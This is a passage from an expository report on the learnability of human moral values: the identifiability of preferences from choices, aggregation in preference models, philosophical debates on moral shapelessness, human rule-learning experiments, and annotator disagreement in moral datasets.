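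The argument is limited because program length depends on the programming language, and in a contrived language the realistic account could be the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann also give only informal arguments that the realistic account is complex, and they call this a conjecture. Moreover, people infer each other's values every day and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as a mistake, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone.

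Asking people for moral judgements does not remove the difficulty, because giving a label is also behaviour. Balagopalan and colleagues found that labellers were lenient when they judged rule-breaking directly. This leniency could reflect a value or a mistake that the labellers would want to correct. The labels fit both readings, so predicting them perfectly would not settle which one is right.

### Assumptions that restore an answer

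If the observer assumes that people always choose what is best for them, it can infer their values from their choices, up to the ambiguities in the table. But it would then conclude that someone who keeps putting off a visit to the dentist wants toothache. A weaker assumption is that people choose partly at random and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This works badly when the mistakes are systematic, because the observer interprets a mistake that someone makes every day as a preference.

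An observer can also list particular biases, such as giving too much weight to the present, and estimate their strength together with the person's values, as in earlier work that Armstrong and Mindermann describe. But the observer has to choose which biases to list, and a wrong list can lead to confident but wrong conclusions. People's own opinions about when they have made a mistake, which seem a natural basis for the list, vary between cultures and even with the order of the questions.

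Combining different kinds of data helps when each kind settles something the others leave open. Skalse and colleagues prove this in general, but add that most of the data sources they studied have similar ambiguities. Their results also depend on people choosing the way the learning method assumes they do.

### Sixty per cent against forty

Pooling many people's choices creates an identifiability problem even when nobody makes mistakes. Suppose 60% of a population mildly prefer option x, which has a utility of 1 for them against 0 for option y. The other 40% strongly prefer y, with a utility of 10 against 0 for x. The average utility across the population is 0.6 for x and 4.0 for y.

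A developer collects one anonymous comparison from each of many people. If everyone picks their favourite, x wins 60% of the comparisons. Chance typically moves this figure by about five percentage points with 100 comparisons and by about half a point with 10,000. But x would also win 60% if the minority preferred y by only 0.1, and x would then have the higher average utility. More comparisons therefore make the 60% more precise without showing which option has the higher average utility.

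A scaling curve would not show the difference, because the error in predicting one person's choice would fall towards the same floor of 40% whether y was, on average, much better or slightly worse.

Now suppose that people choose with some randomness, following the logistic rule

probability of choosing x = 1 / (1 + e^(−b·(utility of x − utility of y)))

Here b measures how consistently people choose. With b = 1, someone who mildly prefers x picks it 73% of the time, while someone who strongly prefers y picks x about once in 22,000 choices. Option x therefore wins about 44% of the comparisons (0.6 × 0.73), and y comes out ahead. People pick the option they like less more often when their preference is mild, so how often they do this gives information about the strength of their preferences that perfectly consistent choices would not.

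How far this helps depends on the amount of randomness:

| Consistency b | Share of comparisons that x wins |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 42% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 1.6 | 50% |
| 3 | 57% |
| Everyone always picks their favourite | 60% |

When choices are very noisy, the logistic curve is nearly a straight line. x's share is then roughly 1/2 plus b/4 times the average difference in utility, so the pooled comparisons rank the options by average utility. As people become more consistent, the curve flattens at both ends. A utility difference of 10 then counts for little more than a difference of 3, and the option most people prefer wins again.

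Noise is more useful when the comparisons come from one person. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, note that many logistic choices by one person would reveal that person's utilities, up to an added constant. They find it far less obvious that noise helps when each observation comes from a mixture of unlabelled users. Someone who nearly always picks y may care ten times as much as other people or choose ten times as consistently. The choices don't distinguish between the two, because they depend only on utility multiplied by consistency (b). To say that y has the higher average utility, a developer has to assume that one person's utility of 10 and another's utility of 1 are on the same scale.

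### Hidden context and vote-counting

Chatbot developers usually train a preference model on pairs of responses. The model gives each response a score, and the standard Bradley-Terry method assumes that people choose between two responses by the logistic rule, with these scores in place of utilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what happens when the model's input leaves out something that affects people's choices, which the paper calls hidden context. This may be who the labeller is, which instructions they followed, or a passing mood.

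The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. The information only slightly annoys them, but it matters a great deal to the minority who could qualify for a grant. A model trained on everyone's choices learns to leave it out, just as x beats y when everyone picks their favourite.

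Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if all pairs come up equally often, the standard method ranks options by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores each option by the average share of people who prefer it to each alternative. With two options, the Borda count agrees with the majority. With more, it may not. Suppose the 60% rank three options x, y, z and the 40% rank them y, z, x:

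- x beats y 60% of the time and z 60% of the time, for an average of 60%.
- y beats x 40% of the time and z every time, for an average of 70%.

The developer reversed the model's ranking of x and y by including z, an option that everyone likes less than y. The model now ranks y above x, although most people still prefer x. Voters can exploit the Borda count by misreporting their preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that labellers could do the same.

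The ranking does match average utility when the hidden context adds variation that is independent and has the same distribution for every option, as momentary inattention might. The 60/40 population fails this condition because opinions about y vary much more widely than opinions about x. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that receives only such comparisons can always recover the order of average utilities, even from unlimited samples.

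The data do identify how often people choose one option over another. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, treat these choice probabilities as the basic content of a comparison dataset. They show that standard training recovers the probabilities exactly when some set of scores fits them. For scores to fit, the odds must multiply, so if x beats y by 3 to 1 and y beats z by 2 to 1, x must beat z by 6 to 1. When no set of scores fits, training finds the closest fit, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often. What the model learns then depends partly on which pairs the developer collected, however many comparisons there are.

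Pairwise choices can also hide which groups exist in a population. Suppose half of one town ranks three customs x, y, z and the other half ranks them z, y, x. In a second town, half the residents rank them y, x, z and half rank them z, x, y. Every comparison splits 50 to 50 in both towns, yet y is everyone's middle choice in the first town and x is in the second, so the natural compromise differs. Asking residents for a full ranking would distinguish the two towns. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a theorem by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices cannot identify the hidden types of labellers, and that rankings of at least three responses are necessary.

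### What hard decisions reveal

Choices that involve no randomness can still reveal the strength of someone's values if the person has to act on incomplete evidence. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) gives the example of a doctor who must decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient carries a loss of c and failing to treat a sick one carries a loss of 1 − c, so the best rule is to treat whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c.

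An observer who knows these probabilities can find c by watching where the doctor's decisions change. If the doctor treats at 26% but not at 24%, then c is about 0.25, so the doctor considers a missed heart attack about three times as bad as unnecessary treatment. To estimate c to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ, Laidlaw and Russell prove that it is enough to observe

m = ln(2/δ) / (p_c·ε)

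decisions, where p_c measures how often patients have a probability close to c. With ε and δ both at 0.05, about 74 decisions are enough if probabilities are spread evenly between zero and one. If patients near the threshold are a tenth as common, the number rises to about 740. If every patient is either certainly having a heart attack or certainly not, p_c is zero and no number of decisions identifies c. Every doctor treats the sick and sends the healthy home, whatever they think about the cost of each mistake.

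The result also covers some doctors who decide badly. If a doctor ignores part of the evidence but otherwise chooses the best available rule, an observer can still recover c without knowing in advance which evidence the doctor ignores, provided the possible rules meet some technical conditions. The number of decisions needed then grows with 1/ε². Limiting mistakes to a specific family is one of the extra assumptions that avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which allows any mistake.

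Moral datasets often leave out the most informative cases. The main ETHICS set, for example, leaves out longer stories that divided the forum's voters. Laidlaw and Russell's theorem covers uncertain facts, not disagreement between voters, but its reasoning applies to any judgement with a threshold. If honesty and kindness conflict only mildly in every story, a model could judge all the stories correctly without learning how much dishonesty people will accept for the sake of kindness.

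### A reported jump in the number of comparisons

A recent result suggests that preference learning may need far more data as soon as the Bradley–Terry model is slightly wrong. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Hong Kong, Guo (2026) considers a learner that must rank n items from pairwise comparisons. Guo measures the model's error by γ, the largest difference between a true choice probability and the probability that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives. When γ is zero, the learner needs about n log n/Δ² comparisons, where Δ is the smallest difference between two items' scores. Guo argues that this number jumps to about n²/γ² once γ passes a threshold, which Guo puts at zero in some parts of the thesis and at about Δ/n in others.

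In Guo's tests with 100 items, the number of comparisons rose from 1,847 at γ = 0 to 15,329 at γ = 0.01. With 500 items, it rose from 19,412 to 387,241. At γ = 0.01, five times as many items needed about 25 times as many comparisons, which is consistent with growth proportional to n².

The formula is less convincing. Since n²/γ² falls as γ rises, it implies that a learner with a badly wrong model needs fewer comparisons than one with a slightly wrong model. The proof in the thesis's appendix derives a requirement of log n/(4γ²) and then equates it with n²/γ². For n = 100, that replaces a numerator of about 1 with one of 10,000. A learner can also avoid the Bradley–Terry model. *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah and Wainwright, 2015) shows that counting how many comparisons each item wins identifies the top items with close to the fewest comparisons any method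 could use. This guarantee requires no assumption about the choice probabilities.

Disagreement between labellers does not measure γ either, and no general formula could convert one into the other. If people split 50 to 50 on every pair, they disagree as much as possible, yet equal scores fit the data perfectly and γ is zero. If everyone prefers x to y, y to z and z to x, they agree completely, but no scores can reproduce the cycle and γ is 0.5. Such cycles can arise when different features decide different comparisons. Pooling groups with different values can also raise γ, but a developer would have to check the model's fit to find out whether it had. Guo nevertheless takes a reported agreement score of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement, to correspond to a γ of 0.08 to 0.12, which would put real preference data far above the threshold.

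Even if Guo's formula is right, it describes a problem that enough data would solve, whereas no amount of data would solve the one in the 60/40 example with consistent choices.

### Taste, translation and diagnosis

These problems also arise outside morality. The arithmetic of the 60/40 example is the same if x and y are lemon and chocolate desserts. A translator turning the English "you" into French must choose between the familiar "tu" and the formal "vous", depending on the relationship between the speakers. That relationship is hidden when sentences are translated in isolation, so a model trained on those translations learns how often translators assumed it was familiar. Laidlaw and Russell's doctor example shows the same difficulty in diagnosis.

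Even a question about a date can have more than one acceptable answer. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. The answer could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A preference model that allows only one winning answer rewards whichever is more popular among its labellers.

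Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians whether each of three responses to a prompt was acceptable, with three people judging each prompt. For 85 of 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses were each accepted by a majority. This shows that choosing a single winner for each prompt discards many responses that most labellers accept. It is weaker evidence for Chua and colleagues' suggestion that the responses reflect distinct cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted each one independently at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would still have more than one majority-accepted response. Participants' written reasons are better evidence on this point.

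Ambiguity is harder to get around in moral questions than in questions of taste, translation or diagnosis. Diners can order different desserts, a translator can ask who is speaking, and a later test can show whether a patient had a heart attack. People who disagree about whether an act is wrong often want one rule for everyone, and they have no test to settle the matter. But this does not mean that a model learns moral labels more slowly than other labels.

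### Targets that avoid the problem

A developer can choose to train a model on something the data do identify. In the 60/40 example with consistent choices, the data identify the share of people who prefer x, and a model that reports 60% is correct. Soft labels apply this idea by recording the share of labellers who give each answer. Estimating one share to within about five percentage points from that item alone takes about 100 labels, though a model can need fewer per item if it learns from similar items. A developer can also have the model predict separately whether people find each response acceptable, as in Chua and colleagues' study, so that several responses can be right.

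Siththaranjan and colleagues trained a model to learn a distribution of utilities for each response. They tested this on a dataset in which some labellers had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without telling the model which instruction applied. The learned distributions showed that the model lacked information relevant to the labellers' choices. In one version of the method, the responses explained 53% of the variation in utility in the combined data, compared with 89% in the helpfulness data and 77% in the harmlessness data.

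Using the distributions also made the model less likely to score harmful responses above safe ones. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, an ordinary preference model did this 25% of the time. Another version of the distributional method, which scored each response by the low end of its distribution, did so 13% of the time. It recognised helpful responses with 66% accuracy, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

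These learned distributions are not necessarily people's true utilities. The method treats the utilities of two responses as independent, but in the 60/40 population the people who like x are exactly those who do not care for y. Even with the correct distribution for each response, the method would predict that x wins 48% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. Since x actually wins 60%, training would push the model away from the correct distributions. A wide distribution is a useful warning of hidden context, but it does not identify the average utility.

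Training a separate model for each group works if the developer knows who belongs to which group and the members of each group have similar values. In the 60/40 example, one model would learn to prefer x and the other y. If ten equally large groups need separate models that share nothing, the developer needs about ten times as much data in total. The developer also has to group people by the differences that matter. Separating the college chatbot's users by region would still mix students who need a Pell Grant with students who do not.

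Using a separate model for each group avoids comparing utilities across groups only if each group can have its own answer. If the same choice must apply to everyone, someone must decide how to combine the models. A majority vote selects x, while maximising average utility selects y. Averaging also requires a measure of how strongly each group feels, which consistent pairwise choices do not provide.

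## Arguments and human studies on whether morality has a learnable pattern

Once a developer has chosen whose judgements a model should learn, the number of examples the model needs depends partly on how simple those judgements are. A few principles take far fewer examples to learn than thousands of unrelated conventions. Philosophers have long argued about whether morality is more like a few principles or many unrelated conventions, and psychologists have tested how people learn new rules from a few examples.

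### The shapelessness claim

Pulling the wings off a fly, reading a classmate's diary aloud and ignoring a friend who begs for an answer may all be cruel, but they involve different movements, objects and words. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell suggested that, for moral words in general, there may be no non-moral description that fits exactly the acts a word applies to, however many examples someone lists. If so, a person might have to understand cruelty already to see why cruel acts belong together.

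Väyrynen, in *Shapelessness in Context*, defines shapelessness as the claim that the things a moral word applies to share no real similarity that people could describe without moral vocabulary. This claim is compatible with the common view that two acts cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. That view rules out opposite verdicts on identical acts, but a new act is never quite identical to an old one, so a learner still has to work out how to judge it.

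The philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a related position, moral particularism. According to *Particular Reasons* (Berker, 2007), particularists deny that anyone can state in finite terms when a feature of an act counts for or against it. For example, keeping a promise usually counts in an act's favour, but it may not if the promise was to do something terrible.

Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. McDowell claimed only to remove a prejudice against it, and the strongest conclusion Väyrynen has seen anyone openly defend is that it may be true for all we know. A complicated pattern is still a pattern, so showing that the non-moral pattern behind "cruel" is too complicated to write down would not establish shapelessness. Väyrynen also argues that if moral words are shapeless, many other words are too. For example, people may be unable to say what all pains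 or beliefs have in common without using psychological terms. Shapelessness would then be a poor reason to expect moral concepts to scale differently from other concepts.

### The argument from finite learning

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued against shapelessness in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). Tsu (2012) sets out their reasoning in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*. People learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases. Jackson, Pettit and Smith argue that the best explanation is that the examples share a pattern the learner has picked up. The pattern may be enormously complex, and the learner may be unable to put it into words.

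The pattern also need not be a single shared feature. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that games have nothing in common except a network of overlapping resemblances. Jackson, Pettit and Smith reply that if some games have feature A, others B and others C, then all have "A or B or C". Tsu objects that such lists can be trivial. Every game is chess or tennis or some other game, but knowing this doesn't help anyone recognise a new one. Tsu adds that people apply "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, which differ in structure and chemistry.

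Twenty yes-or-no features give about a million possible descriptions of an act. If the verdict on each were unrelated to the others, a learner with 10,000 examples would know at most 1% of the verdicts and have to guess the rest. People do much better than guessing on new cases, so Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right that there must be some regularity. But people also make mistakes and disagree, so their success requires only a pattern that covers most cases, not a principle without exceptions.

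*Can a Particularist Learn the Difference Between Right and Wrong?* (1999) is Dancy's reply to an earlier version of the charge. He denied that the similarities people learn from must be ones that only a believer in general principles could accept. Tsu connects this reply with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's work on prototypes, the typical members of a category. People recognise a robin as a bird faster than they do a penguin, which suggests that they compare new cases with typical ones rather than checking for a feature that all birds share.

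In learning theory, however, a prototype is also a pattern. A learner that stores a few typical cruel acts and compares new acts with them is using a compact rule, even if no feature is common to all cruel acts. The learner needs a measure of similarity to make these comparisons. If it can compute that measure from non-moral features, cruelty has a non-moral pattern. But if only someone who already understands cruelty can tell which acts are similar, prototypes don't explain how that person learned the word.

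McDowell answers that people learn a moral word by coming to share a community's interests and feelings. Tsu's example is filial piety, the respect children owe their parents. A Chinese observer may see it in an elderly man who dances in colourful costume for his aged parents, while a foreigner could watch several such performances without understanding why the word applies.

A learner that knows what people care about might still find a compact pattern. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes that much of moral thinking approximates one procedure, looking for arrangements that would benefit everyone involved and that they could agree to. This rule is short, but applying it requires knowing what the people involved want. A learner that already understands people's wants could therefore see a few principles in moral judgements that might look like thousands of unrelated conventions to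 a learner that sees only movements and objects.

### What endless exceptions would do to a learning curve

Jackson, Pettit and Smith give the example of breaking a promise, which seems wrong until we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. If particularists are right, no finite list of such exceptions is complete. A network with a finite number of parameters would then always get some cases wrong, as people would, but its error could keep falling as it grew and trained on more examples.

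The error would fall at a rate that depends on how quickly exceptions multiply as they get rarer. Suppose that the plain rule about promises fails in a tenth of cases, the rule with its first layer of exceptions fails in a hundredth, and so on. Suppose also that the learner can learn an exception only after seeing an example of it. If every layer contains one exception, a learner with ten times as much data learns one more layer and makes a tenth as many errors, so the scaling exponent is 1. If each layer contains more exceptions than the last, each exception is rarer and the exponent is smaller.

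| Exceptions in each layer compared with the one before | Extra data needed to cut the error tenfold | Scaling exponent |
|---|---|---|
| The same number | 10 times | 1 |
| 10 times as many | 100 times | 1/2 |
| 100 times as many | 1,000 times | 1/3 |
| 1,000 times as many | 10,000 times | 1/4 |

In this model, particularism about promises would slow learning without creating an error floor. The same arithmetic applies to the rule that birds fly, which fails for penguins, ostriches and birds with broken wings. A particularist who claims that moral concepts are special would have to show that exceptions to them multiply faster than exceptions to ordinary concepts.

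### Learners that start with moral words

A language model is trained on a great deal of text in which people call acts cruel, explain why and argue about it. If Jackson, Pettit and Smith are right, this text contains many examples of a pattern the model can learn. If McDowell is right, the model could not always identify cruel acts from non-moral descriptions alone. But it doesn't have to, because its training text also contains words such as "heartless" and "humiliating", and shows how competent speakers react to many kinds of behaviour.

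Both views are therefore compatible with the success of the pretrained Llama model that Alizadeh and colleagues tested without moral labels. Shapelessness would be a stronger reason to doubt that a robot could learn "cruel" from camera images and yes-or-no labels alone.

A more revealing experiment would remove every moral word from the descriptions of new acts and ask a model to judge them. If the model did well, its parameters would provide a finite procedure for sorting most of those acts without moral vocabulary. A defender of shapelessness could reply that a calculation with billions of parameters doesn't count as a real similarity. That reply might save the philosophical thesis, but the thesis would no longer give developers a reason to expect learning to fail.

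### Guarini's neural networks

Dancy also suggested that artificial neural networks might show how someone could learn right from wrong without moral principles. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tested this idea by training small networks on moral cases. Wallach (2007), in *Artificial Moral Agents (AMAs)*, describes the first experiment, which used 22 training cases. It counted a case where Jack kills Jill and saves innocent lives as permissible, but not one where he kills her and makes a lot of money. Wallach says the network then classified 38 further cases "relatively" well, but it could not give a principle or a reason for its classifications. It could also pick up a bias against men or women unless Jack and Jill did the same things equally often in the training cases.

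Guarini later trained a network on 59 cases and tested it on 267. Each case combined phrases from a small vocabulary of two people, two actions (killing and allowing to die), six motives and eight consequences. The network received one phrase at a time and copied the values of its 24 internal units into a simple memory after each one. Guarini trained its single output towards 1 for permissible cases and −1 for impermissible ones. He gave it verdicts as each description unfolded, not only at the end, so it received more feedback than one verdict for each of the 59 cases. Some networks could not learn without these intermediate verdicts.

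Some of the cases resembled a thought experiment by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson, in which a kidnapped person wakes up attached to a violinist who will die if the person leaves. Guarini trained the network to classify letting someone die to escape an imposed burden as permissible, but killing for the same purpose as impermissible. After training on four cases of each kind, it classified all 33 test cases of each kind as intended.

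Guarini then examined the values of the network's internal units. The network classified a case of killing to escape a burden as impermissible, but by a standard statistical measure of distance, the internal values for that case were closer to those for the permissible cases. To find out why, Guarini tested parts of the description separately. The network classified "Jack kills Jill", with no motive or consequence, as impermissible. When he replaced "kills" with a meaningless input and kept the escape from a burden, the network classified the case as permissible.

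Guarini concluded that killing consistently pushed the network towards one verdict and escaping a burden pushed it towards the other, although the strength of each effect varied between parts of the network. This is a weak general principle, so the network did not learn in the way Dancy's particularism requires. He raises similar doubts about Dancy's appeal to neural networks in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition*.

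The experiment shows that a network can learn a simple moral pattern from a few dozen cases once someone has picked out the relevant features. The experiment can't test shapelessness, because some of the inputs were partly moral. For example, one input was the consequence that many innocents suffer, and deciding who is innocent takes moral judgement. Guarini also points out that such a network would detect nothing in common between a rape and an enslavement, because neither description includes the victim's loss of control over their own life.

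### The size principle

People can learn a rule from fewer examples than Guarini's network needed. One explanation is Bayesian learning, in which a learner starts with some degree of belief in each possible rule and adjusts it according to how well that rule predicts the examples.

Suppose a narrow rule forbids four kinds of harmful act. A broad rule forbids the same four, and also four ways of letting the harm happen. A newcomer sees five violations, all of them harmful acts. If violations come up at random from whatever the rule forbids, each example had a probability of 1/4 under the narrow rule and 1/8 under the broad one. Five examples therefore favour the narrow rule by (8/4)^5, or 32 to 1. In general,

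odds for the narrow rule = starting odds × (size of broad rule / size of narrow rule)^n

where n is the number of examples. Psychologists call this preference for the smallest rule that fits the size principle. The table shows how quickly it can overcome an initial belief in the broad rule.

| Examples that fit both rules | Odds for the narrow rule, starting even | Odds for the narrow rule, starting at 10 to 1 against |
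|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 102 |

The effect is weaker when the rules are closer in size. If the broad rule covered five kinds of case instead of eight, five examples would favour the narrow rule by only about 3 to 1. The effect also depends on how the examples reach the learner. If parents scold children only for acts because acts are easier to notice, the lack of scolding for omissions is not evidence of what the rule forbids, and the learner should not prefer the narrow rule.

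### Experiments with people

In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues proposed that the size principle explains why many moral rules forbid doing harm but not allowing it. In their experiments, participants saw examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule and then judged whether new cases broke it too. According to *Learning social rules* (2016), participants who had seen someone act and cause an outcome extended the rule to other acts and other outcomes, but not to cases where someone failed to prevent the outcome.

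*Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) reports that a single violation was enough for participants to infer a narrow, act-based rule. The size principle cannot explain this on its own. If the broad rule covers twice as many cases as the narrow one, one example shifts even odds only to 2 to 1 in favor of the narrow rule. Participants must have expected rules to be about acts before they saw any examples.

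Ayars and Nichols suggest that people learn this expectation, though it could be innate. Most rules people encounter forbid acts, so they come to expect the same of new rules. Ayars and Nichols tested this by first teaching participants rules that also covered allowing an outcome, and three such rules were enough to change what participants expected of the next one. This is good evidence that adults can revise the expectation, but it doesn't show how children first acquire it.

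Partington, Nichols and Kushnir studied whether people learn that a rule applies only to a particular group. Adults and the older children in a sample aged five to eight judged this from the statistics of the examples, as the size principle predicts, but the younger children applied rules too widely. Partington and colleagues conclude that an innate tribal bias is not needed to explain why people readily learn rules for one group. The youngest children's results give the Bayesian account the least support, although these children have the most left to learn about morality.

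People can also learn how to approach moral decisions from only a few results. *Learning From Outcomes Shapes Reliance on Moral Rules versus Cost-Benefit Reasoning* reports four experiments, with 2,328 participants in total, using dilemmas in which a moral rule favoured one option and weighing costs and benefits favoured the other. Participants saw the consequences of each choice before the next dilemma. Over 13 choices, they moved towards whichever approach had produced better consequences, and the change carried over to decisions about donating money. However, participants already had views about which consequences were better, so they did not have to learn this from the feedback.

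### Whether children need innate moral knowledge

John Mikhail draws the opposite conclusion from the small number of examples people receive, arguing in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* that children could not work out morality from them unless they were born with part of it. The linguist Noam Chomsky had made the same argument about how children learn grammar. Mikhail says critics underestimate what children learn because they think of simple commands such as "share your toys". In his view, even young children's moral judgements resemble a legal code, with abstract ideas about crimes, accidental injuries, agreements and responsibility.

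Mikhail's argument depends on children lacking the evidence they would need to learn moral rules. Hardly any parent explains that causing harm is worse than allowing it, but under the size principle, children don't need an explanation. If they hear about many violations and all of them are acts, the absence of omissions is evidence that the rule covers only acts.

Complexity alone is not enough to save the argument, because one example can provide evidence about many distinctions at once. Suppose a rule might depend on up to ten independent yes-or-no distinctions, such as act or omission, intended or accidental, and stranger or relative. Each distinction the rule uses halves the number of cases it covers, and the learner starts with even odds on whether the rule uses each one. If the true rule uses all ten, five random violations raise its probability to about 74% against the 1,023 alternatives,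 and ten violations raise it to about 99%.

A learner can do this only if it already has the ten distinctions and knows that rules might depend on them. The experiments with adults assume both. Nichols and colleagues therefore weaken the case for innate moral rules, but children could still be born with the ideas they build rules from, such as intention and harm, or learn those ideas from ordinary experience before applying them to morality.

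### Ordinary words and machines

The size principle came to moral psychology from research on ordinary vocabulary. In *Rational learners and moral rules*, a lecture on the same theory, Nichols (2015) cited work by Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum on how people learn words. A child who hears a new word for three Dalmatians and no other dog has reason to think it means "Dalmatian". If it meant "dog", three Dalmatians in a row would be a strange coincidence. Moral rules present a similar problem, since the examples fit several meanings and nobody lists the cases that don't count. The success of one principle in both areas is modest evidence that people don't need a separate learning mechanism for moral rules. It doesn't show that people learn both equally fast. Testing that would require an experiment that gave the same people moral and non-moral rules of equal size.

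Experiments on human learning show that a few examples can be enough to choose between moral rules when the learner begins with suitable ideas and expectations. But an adult in one of these experiments also has decades of experience with people, language and other rules, and a brain shaped by evolution. Guarini's network began with no knowledge of people, so comparing its 59 cases with the adult's single example puts the network at an unfair disadvantage. A pretrained language model given a few examples is a closer match to the adult, although it has read far more text than any person.

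The experiments also do not predict a machine's scaling exponent. When a learner chooses between two fixed rules by the size principle, the odds against the wrong rule grow exponentially with the number of examples. The networks that Hestness and colleagues measured improved much more slowly, along power laws. Participants in the rule-learning experiments also chose between tidy rules an experimenter had invented, so their speed is weak evidence of how quickly a person or a network would learn all the exceptions to "cruel".

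## How much annotators disagree and what that does to learning

In the experiments where people learned made-up rules, the experimenters knew which new cases broke the rules. Nobody has such an answer key for everyday moral questions, so dataset makers rely on people's judgments, and people often disagree. Disagreement might slow a model's learning, limit the score it can reach, or only make its score understate what it has learned.

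### Agreement in moral datasets

Measured agreement depends heavily on which items a dataset includes. Hendrycks and colleagues removed contested items from ETHICS, so most people would accept the remaining labels. When they asked annotators in India to label the commonsense test set, their answers matched the existing labels 93.9% of the time. Cultural differences, misunderstandings and slips could each explain part of the remaining 6.1%.

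They also collected about 1,000 long stories on which forum voters had split, and tested whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a model is less certain about a random contested story than about a random clear one, so guessing gives 50%. BERT-large scored 58% and RoBERTa-large 69%, so the models' confidence only weakly predicted whether people would disagree.

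For Social Chemistry 101, Forbes and colleagues had workers estimate how many people would agree with a judgement, on a five-step scale from "almost no one" to "universally true". The middle step, about 50%, meant the judgement was controversial. These answers are guesses, and a worker whose friends all think alike may guess too high.

*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) records how votes split on each story. Its Anecdotes dataset has 32,766 stories, with 626,714 votes on who was in the wrong. The stories come from the same Reddit forum as the long ETHICS stories. In a sample of them, 54.4% of votes blamed the other person, 29.8% the story's author, 8.9% nobody and 4.8% everybody, while 2.1% asked for more information. In one story, the author said "Sorry, not interested" to a salesperson and shut the door. The author's friend thought this was rude, but all seven voters blamed the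 salesperson.

The average story has 19 votes, but the median is eight, which is too few to measure a close split. Suppose 60% of the forum would blame the author and 40% would not. The majority among eight random voters would differ from the forum's majority about 29% of the time, with ties settled by a coin flip. With 100 voters, this would happen about 2% of the time.

A newer dataset has many more votes per story. Chen, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments*, gathered 54,827 verdicts on 135 stories from the same forum, with at least 50 for each. They reduced the answers to two, at fault or not at fault, and measured controversy by the share of voters in the minority. The share runs from 0 for a unanimous vote to 0.5 for an even split. At 0.3, two random voters disagree 42% of the time. They deliberately included extra contested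 stories, so we cannot use the dataset to estimate how often ordinary moral questions divide people.

### Disagreement about questions that are not moral

People also disagree about what sentences mean. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset in which four annotators rated, from −5 to 5, how similar two questions were in meaning. For "Have you seen an alien craft?" and "Have you ever seen an alien?", they gave −1, −3, 5 and 4. In another dataset, annotators judged whether "yeah i can believe that" implies "I agree with what you said." Two thought it did, and two thought it left the matter open.

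ChaosNLI, which Yixin Nie, Xiang Zhou and Mohit Bansal published in 2020, has 100 labels for each of about 4,600 items on textual inference, the task of deciding what follows from a sentence. Many items still divided people, but the researchers had chosen most of them because earlier labellers disagreed. Models were almost always right on the items with high agreement and barely better than guessing on those with low agreement. Labels for photographs can also be unreliable. In 2021 Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that at least 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, were wrong.

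Raw agreement rates are hard to compare across such tasks because some answers are much commoner than others. In Scruples, votes on two unrelated stories would match about 40% of the time, mostly because voters so often blame the other person. A statistic called kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who agreed on 70% of items would have a kappa of 0.50 if their answers were distributed as in Scruples, and 0.40 if they chose between two equally common answers.

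On this evidence, people don't disagree unusually often about moral questions. They nearly all agree on filtered moral questions, much as they do on photographs of familiar objects, and contested moral stories divide them much as contested inferences do. But dataset makers chose their items so differently that we can't use these figures to rank the subjects by disagreement. A fair comparison would put random everyday questions of each kind to the same number of people.

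### What wrong test labels do to a score

The identity for random label flips also applies to test labels. If each question has two possible answers and a share η of the labels are wrong at random, then

measured error = η + (1 − 2η) × true error

At η = 0.1, a perfect model therefore scores 90%.

| True accuracy | Score with 5% of labels wrong | Score with 10% wrong | Score with 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
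| 80% | 77% | 74% | 68% |
| 90% | 86% | 82% | 74% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 86% | 77% |
| 100% | 95% | 90% | 80% |

Wrong test labels also make progress look slower. With 10% of labels wrong, when a model's true error falls from 10% to 5%, its measured error falls only from 18% to 14%. A researcher who knows the fraction of wrong labels, η, can recover the true error by subtracting η from the measured error and dividing by 1 − 2η.

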